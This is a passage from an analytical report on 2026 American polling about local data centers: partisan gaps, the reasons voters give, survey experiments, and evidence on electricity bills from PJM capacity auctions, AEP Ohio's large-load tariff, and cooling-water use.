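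| Poll (2026) | What respondents judged | Democrats | Republicans | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center, June–July | New data centers in your area (opposed) | 69% | 54% | 15 |
| Gallup, March | A data center in your area (strongly opposed) | 56% | 39% | 17 |
| Politico/Public First, July | One within three miles of home (opposed) | 53% (Harris voters) | 33% (Trump voters) | 20 |
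| CBS exit poll, November | One in your community (opposed) | 87% | 62% | 25 |
| Marquette Today, August | Costs outweigh benefits, Wisconsin | 94% | 64% | 30 |
| Marquette Today, August | Ban construction for at least a year, Wisconsin | 83% | 53% | 30 |

Gallup's shares are lower partly because they count only strong opponents. Much of the remaining difference in opposition between the surveys comes from the answers that people could choose. In the Politico poll, 41 percent of all respondents were opposed and 24 percent were in favor, according to *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* (2026), an article on the site electoral-vote.com. About a third took neither side, and 63 percent of those who took a side were opposed. The Annenberg survey also offered a neutral answer, which a quarter of respondents chose. Marquette's question pushed people, including Trump voters with no firm view, to choose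 between costs and benefits, and almost everyone did.

Offering a neutral option therefore lowers the opposed share in both parties, and it can turn a Republican majority into a minority. The Politico result suggests that many Trump voters had no settled objection in July, and that majorities in other polls include some people who lean against data centers only when they have to choose.

A mid-August poll of 2,045 registered voters for the research service Heatmap Pro found that 75 percent opposed a data center near their community. Opponents outnumbered supporters by 43 points among Republicans and by 65 points among independents (TechRadar (2026)). If every Republican had taken a side, that 43-point margin would mean that about 71 percent were opposed.

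State polls give some idea of opinion where the ballot measures were concentrated. A Fox News survey found 65 percent of Ohio voters against data centers for AI, and a University of Massachusetts Lowell poll found 72 percent of Maine voters opposed to construction, according to Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. The Ohio figure is lower than the share who voted for restrictions in many of the Ohio towns that held votes. This may be because towns with a live dispute are more hostile to data centers than the state as a whole, although the poll and ballot questions differed.

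### Conservatives and moderates inside the Republican Party

In a survey by the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication, 53 percent of conservative Republicans opposed data centers in their local area, compared with 44 percent of moderate Republicans. If opposition were simply a liberal position that had spread to the middle, moderate Republicans should be more opposed than conservative ones. The program's director, Anthony Leiserowitz, told Spotlight PA (2026) that he wasn't sure he had ever seen a chart with conservative Republicans closer to liberal Democrats than moderate Republicans were.

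The finding is somewhat uncertain because polls usually include few moderate Republicans. With 300 conservative and 130 moderate Republicans, for example, the difference between the groups would have a margin of error of about ten points, which is larger than the reported nine-point gap.

In a February survey for Climate Power, an advocacy group that campaigns for clean energy, half of conservatives and half of moderates said they did not support building AI data centers close to where people live, compared with 58 percent of liberals (Climate Power (2026)). Those groups include people of all parties, so the survey is only a rough check on differences between parties. It suggests that conservatives were about as opposed as moderates, but a larger sample would be needed to show that they were more opposed.

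### Both parties moved, but Democrats moved further

Opposition grew quickly. The Annenberg figure rose from 49 to 61 percent in about four months. In Politico's poll, supporters outnumbered opponents 37 percent to 28 in January, but by July opponents led by 17 points. An earlier survey, Navigator Research's *Views of AI and Data Centers*, found the public almost evenly divided, with Republicans favoring local data centers by 15 points and Democrats opposing them by five.

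Marquette's polls in Wisconsin are the best record of how the parties changed, because the pollsters repeated nearly the same question five times. The table shows the share who said that the costs outweigh the benefits:

| Date | Republicans | Independents | Democrats | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 53% | 55% | 56% | 3 |
| February 2026 | 55% | 76% | 85% | 30 |
| March 2026 | 62% | 69% | 77% | 15 |
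| July 2026 | 67% | 71% | 88% | 21 |
| August 2026 | 64% | 80% | 94% | 30 |

In October 2025, Republicans and Democrats were almost equally likely to oppose data centers. Over the next ten months, opposition rose 11 points among Republicans and 38 points among Democrats, which widened the gap between the parties.

In February, Charles Franklin, who directs the poll, pointed to the new partisan divide over data centers and recalled having predicted it: "I now rest my case" (Marquette Wire's *New Marquette University Law School Poll shows polarization over national issues*). He later told Pluribus News that data centers were the issue on which Democrats, Republicans and independents were most likely to agree, and that they "don't have a partisan friend". These remarks can both be true because the parties' majorities are on opposite sides of most issues in Wisconsin, but on the same side on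 data centers despite a 30-point gap.

The individual numbers in this series are noisy. In August, Marquette put the data center questions to a random half of its sample, which would have included roughly 200 Republicans and fewer than 60 independents. The Republican figures could easily be off by eight points in either direction, so we can't be sure that a majority of Wisconsin Republicans favored a one-year ban, even though the split was 53 to 46 in favor. In October 2025, Marquette also told respondents that Microsoft had dropped a project after local opposition. Later versions of the question left this out. If the difference in wording had any effect, it probably raised opposition in October and made the later increase look smaller.

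Other evidence suggests that Wisconsin was not unusual. In its April national survey, Marquette Law School (2026) found that opposition was increasing among all partisan groups. According to the Washington Examiner, the Politico poll showed that hostility had grown faster among Democrats than among Republicans.

### A local site, a national policy and AI in general

Voters are more likely to oppose a data center when it would be closer to home. When Stockton University asked New Jersey voters about building data centers nationally, 40 percent were in favor and 40 percent were opposed. Opposition rose to 52 percent for construction in New Jersey and 65 percent for construction in their own town.

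Republicans' support for data centers depends more on location than Democrats' does. In April, 47 to 52 percent of Republican voters supported building data centers nationally, while 53 to 55 percent opposed building them locally, according to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026). Among Democrats, only 23 or 24 percent supported national construction, and 73 to 76 percent opposed local construction. Democratic opponents were thus likely to object to data centers in general, while Republican opponents were more likely to accept them elsewhere. Polls about local sites therefore show the most cross-party agreement, but that agreement is not evidence of support for a national moratorium.

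Comparisons with other projects suggest that opposition to data centers is more than ordinary reluctance to have anything built nearby. In Gallup's March survey, 71 percent opposed a data center in their area, while 53 percent opposed a nuclear power plant. *Boy, Do Voters Hate Data Centers* reports on an August survey by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, in which 26 percent favored data centers and 46 percent opposed them. Every other project in that survey had more supporters than opponents, including new housing (58 to 15), highways (48 to 18) and wind farms (43 to 22).

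Ballot wording seems to have had a similar effect. Across the 47 measures then on Lundry's list, the side favoring restrictions averaged 76 percent where the ballot language included the words "data center" and 64 percent in the nine measures where it didn't. The measures also differed in other ways, so the wording may not explain the whole gap. Lundry thinks people find it easier to vote against a building they can picture than to get excited about a procedure.

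Questions about AI in general don't directly measure opposition to data centers. In September, the Associated Press, the polling center NORC and the University of Chicago's energy institute asked about the environmental effects of AI and found that concern had grown over the past year (PBS News' *The one issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms*, 2026). In the 2025 version of that survey, the parties agreed more about AI than about any other industry included, with a 13-point gap in concern (EPIC's *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*). Worrying about an industry's environmental effects is a weaker position than wanting to keep its buildings out of town, so the results don't establish as much unity as the PBS headline suggests.

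### The reasons people gave

Pollsters got different rankings of reasons depending on whether people answered in their own words or chose from a list.

In April, Gallup asked opponents of data centers for their reasons. Half mentioned the resources that data centers use, including 18 percent who cited water and 18 percent energy. Another 16 percent mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five mentioned local quality of life, such as traffic, population growth or a better use for the land. A similar share gave economic reasons, including higher utility bills. Most of the rest had concerns about AI itself.

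When TrueDot asked voters what worried them about data centers, the most common answer was higher electricity bills, at 23 percent. Harms from AI and strain on the power grid followed at 15 percent each, then water at 13 percent. Bills were the top answer in TrueDot's survey but a minority answer in Gallup's. Part of the difference may come from how answers were coded, because someone who tells Gallup that data centers "use too much energy" could be thinking of the climate, the grid or a monthly bill.

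Another Gallup result doesn't fit easily with Lundry's view that the election was about bills. Among people who worry about the quality of the environment, 78 percent opposed a local data center, compared with 52 percent of those who don't worry. For worry about the availability and cost of energy, the figures were 73 and 65 percent. Environmental worry predicted opposition much better than energy worry did. However, Democrats worry more about the environment and also oppose data centers more, so party may explain some of the 26-point difference. The 65 percent opposition among people who don't worry about energy suggests that many opponents have other reasons.

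**Electricity and water.** The University of Virginia's data offer the most useful comparison by party because people gave reasons in their own words. "Water" and "power" were by far the most common words among both Democrats and Republicans. In the February survey for Climate Power, 62 percent of liberals, 64 percent of moderates and 67 percent of conservatives picked higher utility costs as the most concerning effect. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) also concluded that worries about electricity rates, water and jobs cut across party lines. Utility and water records are better evidence than surveys on whether data centers actually raised bills or drained wells.

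The parties' language differed most clearly on the environment. Respondents from both parties used the word "environment" in the Virginia survey, but Democrats used it much more often. A Republican may object to water use as a threat to a farm or household well, while a Democrat may object to it as environmental damage, and a word count can't separate those meanings.

**Jobs and taxes.** Supporters of data centers talk about jobs more than opponents do. In Gallup's survey, 55 percent of supporters mentioned employment and 13 percent mentioned tax revenue. Opponents in the Virginia survey also mentioned jobs, but far less often than water. Climate Power (2026) published a survey that asked people to choose between two statements. Fifty-four percent of Harris voters and 44 percent of Trump voters agreed that data centers often get large tax breaks and bring new burdens without enough relief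 for the community. Only 14 percent of Harris voters and 18 percent of Trump voters chose the statement that data centers fund schools and lower residents' taxes. About a third of each group weren't sure, so this grievance was shared across parties but less widely known than electricity costs.

**Land and noise.** Gallup's figures on land, traffic and noise combine all opponents, so they don't show whether rural Republicans care more about farmland or suburban Democrats care more about noise. In Virginia's survey, respondents from both parties used the words "noise" and "nature", but much less often than they mentioned water and power.

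Dislike of AI contributes to opposition, but it probably doesn't explain the jump in 2026. Opposition to local data centers rose 12 points between Annenberg's spring and summer surveys, while the share of people who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country was statistically unchanged, at 42 percent in the spring and 39 percent in the summer. Heavy AI users were more optimistic about the technology than people who never used it, but 60 percent of them opposed a local data center, compared with 64 percent of nonusers. An earlier survey by Caltech researchers found that heavier AI users were more supportive of local data centers, so the relationship between AI use and support may have changed as the dispute spread.

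Some voters were angry about how decisions were made. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said politicians not listening had affected their vote, while 23 percent mentioned the facilities themselves. Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns in Texas and Michigan, said in the webinar Mills covered that voters felt the world was slipping out of their control, and that they weren't angry about one specific thing AI had done.

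Together, the polls suggest that electricity and water are the top concerns for voters of both parties, that environmental harm ranks higher among Democrats, and that tax breaks bother Harris voters somewhat more than Trump voters. How jobs, land, noise and distrust rank within each party is much less certain. Most people also have several reasons for their view. In the Virginia survey, close to 80 percent of both supporters and opponents said all five listed factors had influenced them: quality of life, the local economy, AI development, the environment and local resources.

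Democrats and Republicans shared reasons for opposing data centers but differed on the remedy. When the pollster TIPP asked in August what should be done about the demand for electricity, 26 percent of Democrats and 21 percent of Republicans chose slowing the construction of data centers (Issues & Insights, 2026). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose building more power plants (18 percent to 7 percent), while Democrats were more likely to choose more renewable energy (29 percent to 23 percent).

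### What survey experiments can add

The reasons voters give for opposing data centers are weak evidence of what caused their opposition. They may repeat a complaint they have heard, or use a respectable argument to defend a gut feeling. Experiments can help identify causes by giving randomly chosen groups different information and comparing their answers.

In *AI Data Centers Are Not Popular, But Does It Matter?*, Caltech researchers Clark and Halsey (2026) report on a December 2025 survey of 2,247 registered voters. They wanted to test some commentators' theory that much of the opposition to data centers' water use arises because people lack context about how much water industry uses. All respondents read that a Microsoft data center in Iowa had used 11.5 million gallons of water and about 110 gigawatt-hours of electricity in one month. One third also read that the water would fill 17 Olympic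 swimming pools or supply seven typical golf courses for a month. Another third read that the electricity would power 100,000 homes or one new aluminum smelter. The last third got no comparison.

The comparisons made little difference. In each group, more than 60 percent opposed a local hyperscale data center and more than a quarter weren't sure. With about 750 people per group, the experiment could have missed an effect smaller than about five percentage points, but it should have detected a large one. This is evidence against the idea that a good comparison would win people over. The experiment didn't measure how much water or electricity use matters to people, because all three groups saw the raw amounts. To measure that, the researchers would have needed a group that read nothing about resources.

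Project terms seem to matter more than comparisons do. In Climate Power's *Research on AI Data Centers, Costs, and Pollution*, voters opposed data centers powered by fossil fuels by 16 points and supported those powered by clean energy by 25 points. This 41-point swing is very large, but Climate Power campaigns for clean energy. Neither question specified a site near the respondent's home, where the swing might be much smaller.

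Opposition to data centers rose to almost 60 percent when pollsters added a hypothetical $50 cost increase, according to E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*. The political scientist Christopher Borick told E&E that losing support so quickly shows how fragile it was. But price tags make nearly everything less popular. In a 2023 University of Chicago poll, a majority supported paying $1 a month to combat climate change, but just 36 percent supported paying $40. The data center result shows that people dislike paying, but it doesn't show that bills are why they oppose data centers.

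The University of Virginia asked people who didn't support a local data center what hypothetical one-time tax rebate would change their minds. The median answer was $10,000, and 22 percent would accept only payments above $1 million. Most therefore named a price, but it was far more than towns normally offer. The researchers estimated that paying every resident of a median-sized county would cost $240 million.

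The president's name can affect the answers too. The Rainey Center, a policy group, described Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge to voters as a requirement that technology companies build their own power plants so that residents' electricity prices are not affected. Overall, 56 percent supported it and 14 percent opposed it. Support was highest among Republicans, at 65 percent, and lowest among Democrats, at 46 percent. Democrats worry about electricity costs at least as much as about most other effects of data centers, so their lower support may be a reaction to Trump's name or to doubts that companies would comply. Asking a random half of the sample about the pledge without naming Trump could have separated these two explanations.

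None of these tests measured how much Republican or Democratic opposition would disappear if a single grievance were removed, for example if bills stayed flat or a project used no fresh water.

### Shared opposition and a Democratic advantage

On November 23, Climate Power published a memo claiming that Democrats had won the argument over data centers. It relied on a post-election Hart Research survey in which voters in battleground districts gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue. Climate Power said neither party had held an edge in August. The same voters agreed, by 56 percent to 20, that Trump and Republicans put data centers ahead of the American people (NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026)).

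Climate Power has a stake in this result. The group advocates requiring technology companies to power new data centers with new clean energy, and in its memo it urged the incoming Democratic majority in Congress to do so. A finding that the issue helped Democrats makes that advice more attractive to them. The group also chose which results to release, and anyone who dislikes Trump would find it easy to agree with the wording about putting data centers "ahead of the American people". The 21-point figure should therefore be treated as a sponsor's estimate, and it applies only to battleground districts.

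Other polls make some Democratic advantage plausible. *Marquette Law School Poll finds Crowley at 51%, Tiffany 44%* (Conway, 2026) reports that registered voters in Wisconsin saw David Crowley, the Democratic candidate for governor, as doing more about data centers than his Republican opponent, based on 818 interviews in October. In Ohio's Senate race, voters who opposed data centers in their community backed the Democrat, Sherrod Brown (CBS News, 2026).

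The Democratic advantage is consistent with the Republican opposition in the exit polls because whether a voter wants a data center nearby is a different question from which party the voter prefers on the subject. A Republican can oppose a data center and trust neither party to stop it. Suppose 45 percent of voters prefer Democrats on data centers, 24 percent prefer Republicans and 31 percent choose neither. Democrats then lead by 21 points, even if most voters in each group oppose a local data center.

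Distrust of both parties was common earlier in the year. In Climate Power's February research, voters saw random pairs of officials and institutions and chose which they trusted more to protect communities from data centers. Voters' own governors won 66 percent of their pairings, Democrats in Congress won 48 percent and Republicans in Congress won 43 percent.

Democrats may have gained ground after that partly because they talked about the issue more. They accounted for $234 million of the $311 million spent on ads that mentioned AI data centers, according to AdImpact figures in Climate Power's memo. But voters were also turning toward Democrats for other reasons, and people who already prefer a party tend to rate it favorably on whatever issue a pollster mentions. A poll taken after the election can't separate those explanations.

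It is also unclear how many votes the advantage produced. Britschgi cited an analysis of advertising in which Democrats who featured data centers tended to do worse than Democrats who didn't. He suggested that candidates of both parties had turned against data centers, which made it hard for a Democrat to stand out. Campaigns also tend to spend the most in close races, so weaker results there wouldn't prove the message failed. Opposition to data centers seldom led Republican voters to vote for the other party. CBS News found that most of them opposed a data center in their area, but they still voted predominantly for Republican candidates.

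## Electricity bills: the grievance and the records

In TrueDot's survey, voters named higher electricity bills as their main worry about data centers. Auction results suggest that data centers pushed up power costs in the region that includes Ohio, where voters decided more than half of the November measures. Across the country, though, inflation-adjusted electricity prices fell in the years up to 2024 in the states where electricity use grew fastest.

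### How a data center can raise a bill

Besides the electricity a household uses, its bill covers local wires, long-distance transmission lines and "capacity", a payment to power plant owners for having enough plants ready in the hours of the year when demand is highest.

A large data center often needs new substations and transmission lines. The utility builds them first, then recovers the cost over many years through the rates all its customers pay. If the data center uses less power than its developer asked for, or never opens, the other customers keep paying for the equipment. Utilities that own their power plants can spread the cost of a new plant the same way.

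Capacity works differently in Ohio, which belongs to PJM Interconnection, a grid operator that serves 67 million people in 13 states and Washington, D.C. PJM forecasts peak demand for a coming "delivery year" (June to May) and holds an auction in which plant owners offer to be available. It takes the cheapest offers first, and the most expensive offer it accepts sets the price for all of them. When data centers push up the forecast, PJM has to accept more expensive offers, and households pay more for capacity even if they use no more power.

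### How it can lower one

New demand lowers electricity rates only when it costs less per megawatt-hour to serve than the utility's existing average. This can happen because many of a utility's costs, such as poles and debt, barely change when it sells more power. Suppose a utility has costs of $1 billion a year and sells 10 million megawatt-hours, so it charges $100 for each. A data center then buys another 2 million. The average cost falls to about $92 if serving the data center adds $100 million in costs, but rises to about $108 if it adds $300 million.

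Even then, customers may not get the saving. Burgess (2026) writes in *Data centers could lower your electricity bill. Will utilities let them?* that some utilities ask regulators to set rates using updated costs but older, lower sales. In the example, the utility would divide its updated costs of $1.1 billion by its old sales of 10 million megawatt-hours and charge $110 per megawatt-hour, although its average cost had fallen to $92.

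### One household's capacity charge

PJM's auction prices are in dollars per megawatt-day, the price of keeping one megawatt available for one day. A household that needs 3 kilowatts (0.003 megawatts) at the time of peak demand therefore owes

0.003 × price × 30

for a 30-day month. The price for 2024/25 was about $29, according to *AEP Ohio Data Center Tariff*, a cost guide for data center operators. OPIS's *PJM's 2028/2029 Capacity Auction Clears at Price Cap for Third Time* gives the three most recent prices.

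| Delivery year | Price per megawatt-day | Monthly charge for 3 kilowatts |
|---|---|---|
| 2024/25 | About $29 | $2.61 |
| 2026/27 | $329.17 | $29.63 |
| 2027/28 | $333.44 | $30.01 |
| 2028/29 | $325.00 | $29.25 |

The charge rose by about $27 a month in two years, and most of that increase came from the auction for the year that began in June 2025. The last three prices are almost the same because each hit a cap that PJM set in coordination with the region's governors and federal regulators. Without the cap, the latest auction would have cleared at $554.72, according to New Project Media's *PJM auction hits price cap, clears 6.8 GW short of reliability requirement*. The same household would then have owed about $50 a month.

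Actual bills don't follow these figures exactly. Customers also pay for a reserve above the forecast peak, which raises the charge somewhat. But buyers who own power plants or have private supply contracts aren't exposed to the auction price (PJM, 2026).

### How much of the increase came from data centers

Monitoring Analytics, the independent company that monitors PJM's markets, has estimated the effect of data centers on four auctions. Its analysts ran alternative versions of the auctions and attributed the difference in cost to data center demand.

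| Delivery year | Total auction cost | Cost due to data centers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025/26 | $14.7 billion | $9.3 billion | 63% |
| 2026/27 | About $16.1 billion | $7.3 billion | 45% |
| 2027/28 | $16.4 billion | $6.5 billion | 40% |
| 2028/29 | $16.4 billion | $6.3 billion | 38% |

The first row comes from RTO Insider, a trade publication. Monitoring Analytics' *2025 State of the Market Report for PJM* (2026) gives the second estimate as an 82.1 percent increase over what the auction would otherwise have cost, which works out to 45 percent of the auction's total cost. The third row is from Utility Dive, and the last is from Monitoring Analytics' *Market Monitor Report* (2026), which gives a total of $29.4 billion for all four auctions.

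If data centers caused 45 percent of the cost for 2026/27, they account for about $13 of the household's $29.63 a month. Monitoring Analytics found that data centers' effect on capacity costs added $11.11 to the wholesale price of each megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026. A household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more if its supplier passed on the full amount, slightly less than the first estimate. A family would notice that increase, but it is well short of the full increase in the capacity charge.

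The data center share fell from 63 to 38 percent even though the data center demand in PJM's forecasts rose from 7,927 to 21,470 megawatts. The price cap probably explains much of this. Once the price reaches the cap, additional data center demand causes a shortage instead of raising the price further. The latest auction left PJM 6,831 megawatts short of its reliability target.

Much of this money pays for demand that doesn't exist yet. Utility Dive reported that about $6.2 billion of the $6.5 billion for 2027/28 was due to unbuilt data centers that could open by June 2027. At the time of the auction in December 2025, PJM (2025) attributed nearly 5,100 of the 5,250 megawatts of growth in its peak forecast to data centers. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) cites the monitor's finding that forecasts of future data centers raised the price by 61 percent, while existing and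 committed ones raised it by 4 percent. If developers cancel many of those projects, customers will have paid higher prices because of data centers that never opened.

Data centers were only part of the reason power became more expensive. Wholesale power in PJM cost $114.50 per megawatt-hour in the first half of 2026, up from $76.16 a year earlier. About 61 percent of the increase came from the price of the electricity itself, which averaged $155 in January but less than $50 from March to June. Capacity accounted for about a third. However, as Utility Dive (2026) notes, the monitor's $11 estimate leaves out any effect on electricity prices or transmission costs, so the full effect of data centers may be larger.

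The market's rules may also have worsened the shortage. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) cites a May report in which PJM concluded that its current auctions can't secure enough supply, partly because they guarantee a price for only one year.

### What national studies found

Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a federal research center, compared states' retail electricity prices from 2019 to 2024. They found that inflation-adjusted prices fell in the states where electricity use grew fastest and generally rose where use shrank, according to the American Public Power Association. The pattern held in a regression, a statistical method that can separate the effect of demand from other influences on price, and demand growth was among the most consistent factors.

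Energy consultancy E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Texas and Virginia had the largest increases in demand, mostly from data centers, and the smallest rate increases. In California and New York, demand fell and prices rose the most. E3 also cites analyses in which data centers paid utilities more than it cost to serve them, and a Georgia Tech paper that found a small increase in rates.

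These comparisons are good evidence that more demand doesn't always raise rates, but weaker evidence that data centers lower them, because developers look for places with cheap power and spare grid capacity. California also had costs that had little to do with demand. Spending to prevent wildfires and pay for their damage added about four cents per kilowatt-hour between 2019 and 2024, according to a study cited by the Institute for Energy Research, a free-market think tank.

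The national trend may have changed in 2025. Berkeley Lab found that retail electricity prices rose 2.5 percent that year after adjusting for inflation, whereas in previous years they had roughly kept pace with it. E&E News' *Electricity prices outpace inflation as data centers proliferate* called this a potential warning signal. This is only one year of data, and a national average can't show how much of the rise came from data centers.

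### Why both findings can be right

The two sets of findings mostly cover different years. Berkeley Lab's state comparison ends in 2024, and PJM's first very expensive delivery year began in June 2025. Virginia's small rate increases and the monitor's multibillion-dollar figure can therefore both be accurate, even though Virginia is in PJM.

They also describe different conditions. When a grid has spare power plants and lines, a new customer helps pay for equipment that already exists. Once that spare capacity is gone, the next customer needs new equipment and, in PJM, also raises the price paid to existing plants. Much of the country had spare capacity in the years Berkeley Lab studied, while PJM's last two auctions were the first in which the whole region fell short of its reliability target.

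A data center can spread a utility's fixed costs only after it starts buying power, but PJM's auctions count its forecast demand before it opens. In the first half of 2026, PJM's customers used only 2.5 percent more electricity than a year earlier, while capacity costs per megawatt-hour tripled. Some savings could still come later if the new data centers open and regulators pass the savings on.

The monitor estimated the effect on one part of the bill, while Berkeley Lab looked at the whole price. A household could pay $13 more for capacity but save a few dollars on wires, and neither study measured the net effect for an Ohio household in 2026. *AI data centers* (Neuman, 2026) likewise reported that it is difficult to determine how much residential customers benefit and how much they pay.

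### AEP Ohio's attempt to make data centers pay

Several utilities have adopted large-load tariffs, which are terms meant to make very big customers cover the costs they cause. AEP Ohio had stopped connecting new data centers in the Columbus area because its grid couldn't take more, and in May 2024 it asked the Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) to approve separate terms for them.

Two coalitions then proposed rival settlements. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, an industry association and a manufacturers' group backed one. AEP Ohio, the commission's staff, Walmart and the Ohio Consumers' Counsel, which represents households, backed the other. The commission adopted the second in July 2025, saying its terms would protect other customers if data centers left expensive new equipment underused (PUCO, 2025).

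AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies to new data centers and expansions of 25 megawatts or more. After a start-up period of up to four years, the largest customers must pay for at least 85 percent of the power they reserved, even if they use less. A data center that reserves 200 megawatts and uses 80 would pay for 170. According to the law firm Vorys, the earlier minimum was 65 percent, or 130 megawatts in this example.

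The contract runs for eight years after the start-up period. A company can leave after the fifth of those years if it pays three more years of minimum charges. Unless it has a strong credit rating and plenty of cash, it must put up collateral worth half the contract's total minimum charges. If it cancels before the power is connected, it must repay AEP Ohio for everything the utility has built for it.

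These terms made many developers reconsider. AEP Ohio had reported interest in 30,000 megawatts, about three times the highest recent combined demand of all its customers. Developers representing about 13,000 megawatts paid for an engineering study, and developers signed contracts for only 5,642 megawatts, according to Evans in *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working*. AEP Ohio considers this proof that the tariff filtered out speculative projects.

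The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disagrees. Its president told Evans that AEP Ohio had never used the 30,000 figure in its planning and had not lowered the forecast it gives PJM. If so, the tariff has done less to reduce capacity prices than the drop to 5,642 suggests. The association has an interest in the dispute because its members are large power users who don't want to face similar terms. Its energy group has appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that the tariff is discriminatory, and the parties had filed their briefs by late March 2026, according to Hall (2026). An expert witness for the association testified that the tariff could add billions of dollars to customers' costs, according to the association's *AEP Hits Record Earnings, Data Center Tariff Positions AEP for Even More* (2025).

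Others worry that the tariff is too strict. *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026), from the Buckeye Institute, a free-market think tank in Columbus, warned that the tariff could drive data centers, and their investment and taxes, to other states. Their departure could lower some costs for AEP Ohio's customers, but it wouldn't lower capacity prices if the developers moved to Indiana or Pennsylvania, where PJM also operates.

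The tariff's biggest gap is its exemption for contracts signed before it took effect. Those contracts cover 12,219 megawatts, about two-thirds of the nearly 18,000 megawatts now under contract. Regulators went further in April 2026, when they approved a minimum monthly charge for new data center customers, according to WYSU's *State utilities commission approves AEP Ohio rate changes* (2026). In August they also ordered AEP Ohio to add more protections for other customers, according to Ford's *AEP Ohio Ordered to Protect Customers From Rising Energy Costs* (2026).

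### Does the industry pay its own way?

The technology companies that signed Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge promised to pay the full cost of the power they use. Where a strict tariff applies, that is roughly what happens with the cost of power lines. If a company posts collateral and pays for 85 percent of its reserved power over eight years or more, other customers face much less risk.

The claim is weaker for capacity. Suppose existing customers need 1,000 megawatts and the price is $100 per megawatt-day. Then a 50-megawatt data center arrives and pushes the price up to $120. The company pays the full $6,000 a day for its own capacity, but the other customers' bill also rises, from $100,000 a day to $120,000. The extra $20,000 goes to the owners of power plants.

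High prices should eventually attract new plants and bring the price down, but so far the response has been small. The latest auction brought in 525 megawatts from new plants and upgrades, less than a tenth of the shortfall. Monitoring Analytics still recommends that PJM move data centers into a separate auction, where they would buy their own capacity without raising the price for anyone else. That recommendation is good evidence that data centers don't yet cover all the costs they cause in PJM.

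Five data center companies gave $8.4 million toward AEP Ohio customers' bills. The money would help about 21,000 people (Shillcock, 2026, *Few Ohioans facing higher electric bills will benefit*). That is about $400 each, a meaningful sum. But the total is very small next to the $6.3 billion that Monitoring Analytics attributes to data centers in the latest auction, though the larger figure covers all of PJM.

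### The same charge in red and blue states

PJM's latest auction set one price for its whole territory, which includes states that voted for Trump in 2024, such as Ohio and West Virginia, and others that voted for Harris, such as New Jersey and Maryland. Households pay for capacity whether or not they use AI or live near a data center. This makes bills unusual among complaints about data centers, since noise and lost farmland mainly affect people who live close to a site. The burden may still be uneven, as CBS News' *Rising energy costs from AI data centers land hardest on lower income* reported on a study in which lower-income, rural households carried a disproportionate share of the costs, and many rural areas vote Republican.

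A single price also means that a local ban does little to hold down local bills. If Sunbury keeps out a data center and the developer builds it elsewhere in PJM, Sunbury's households still pay the same capacity price. Voters who backed a ban because of their bills may therefore have been mainly registering a protest. A ban can spare a town the noise and the loss of land, but lower capacity prices would require fewer data centers across the region, more power plants or different auction rules.

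People who agree that bills are too high disagree about the cause. Robert Routh of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, blamed data center growth for pushing PJM's price to its cap, according to News From The States. The Institute for Energy Research accepts that AI adds to demand but also blames the Biden administration's push to electrify cars and heating. The Center for Jobs and the Economy's *Do Data Centers Drive Higher Electricity Prices?* argues that high prices correlate with state renewable energy rules, not with data centers.

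In Ohio, some of the blame falls on the utility. News From The States reported that Consumers' Counsel Maureen Willis supported AEP Ohio's tariff but was also investigating the company's infrastructure spending, which had nearly doubled in five years. Lindsey Short, the Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy director, said in the association's *Data Center Fight Heads Toward Ballot* (2026) that a backlash was inevitable when customers felt that costs were being shifted and "utilities are writing the rules". Short opposed a statewide ban and called for protecting existing customers instead.

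## Water, jobs and tax breaks: the grievances and the records

A data center can raise electricity bills across a whole region, but its cooling water comes from a particular river, aquifer or city system. Complaints about water can therefore be well founded in a particular town, even though they are weak as a claim about the whole country.

### How cooling uses water

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. In evaporative cooling, water absorbs that heat and flows to a cooling tower, where some of it evaporates and carries the heat away. Minerals build up in the water that stays behind, so operators regularly drain some of it and add fresh water.

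A closed-loop system circulates the same liquid past the chips and releases the heat through radiators or chillers. Very little liquid escapes, but the fans and chillers usually need more electricity than evaporative cooling does. Some sites cool their indoor closed loop by evaporating water outdoors in hot weather, so a "closed-loop" site may still consume water. Meta (2026) says its closed-loop campus in Lebanon, Indiana, will use no water for most of the year, which leaves open how much it will use in the hottest weeks.

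Water experts distinguish between the water a user withdraws from a source and the part it consumes, which doesn't return to that source. Cooley and Shimabuku (2026) compiled figures on 65 facilities worldwide in *How Much Water Do Data Centers Use?*, a paper for the Pacific Institute, a water research group. The typical facility consumed 74 percent of the water it withdrew. The average across all US public water supplies is about 12 percent, largely because most of the water that goes down household drains returns to rivers after treatment. A data center therefore removes much more water from a watershed than a group of homes that withdraws the same amount.

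### Small nationally, large in one town

US data centers consumed between 200 and 580 million gallons of fresh water a day in 2023, less than 0.5 percent of the country's freshwater use, according to the America First Policy Institute, a pro-Trump think tank. That is less than 1 percent of the water used for irrigation, which takes more than 100 billion gallons a day. The institute calculates that leaking pipes lose about 15 times as much drinking water as data centers use. It has a political interest in defending the industry, but it is right that data centers are not depleting the country's water supply.

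The national estimates vary mainly because researchers disagree about how to count the water that power plants use to generate a data center's electricity. Cooley and Shimabuku cite studies in which this indirect use is 2.4 to 12 times the direct use. If data centers directly used 50 million gallons a day for cooling, the total would be 170 million with the lowest multiplier and 650 million with the highest.

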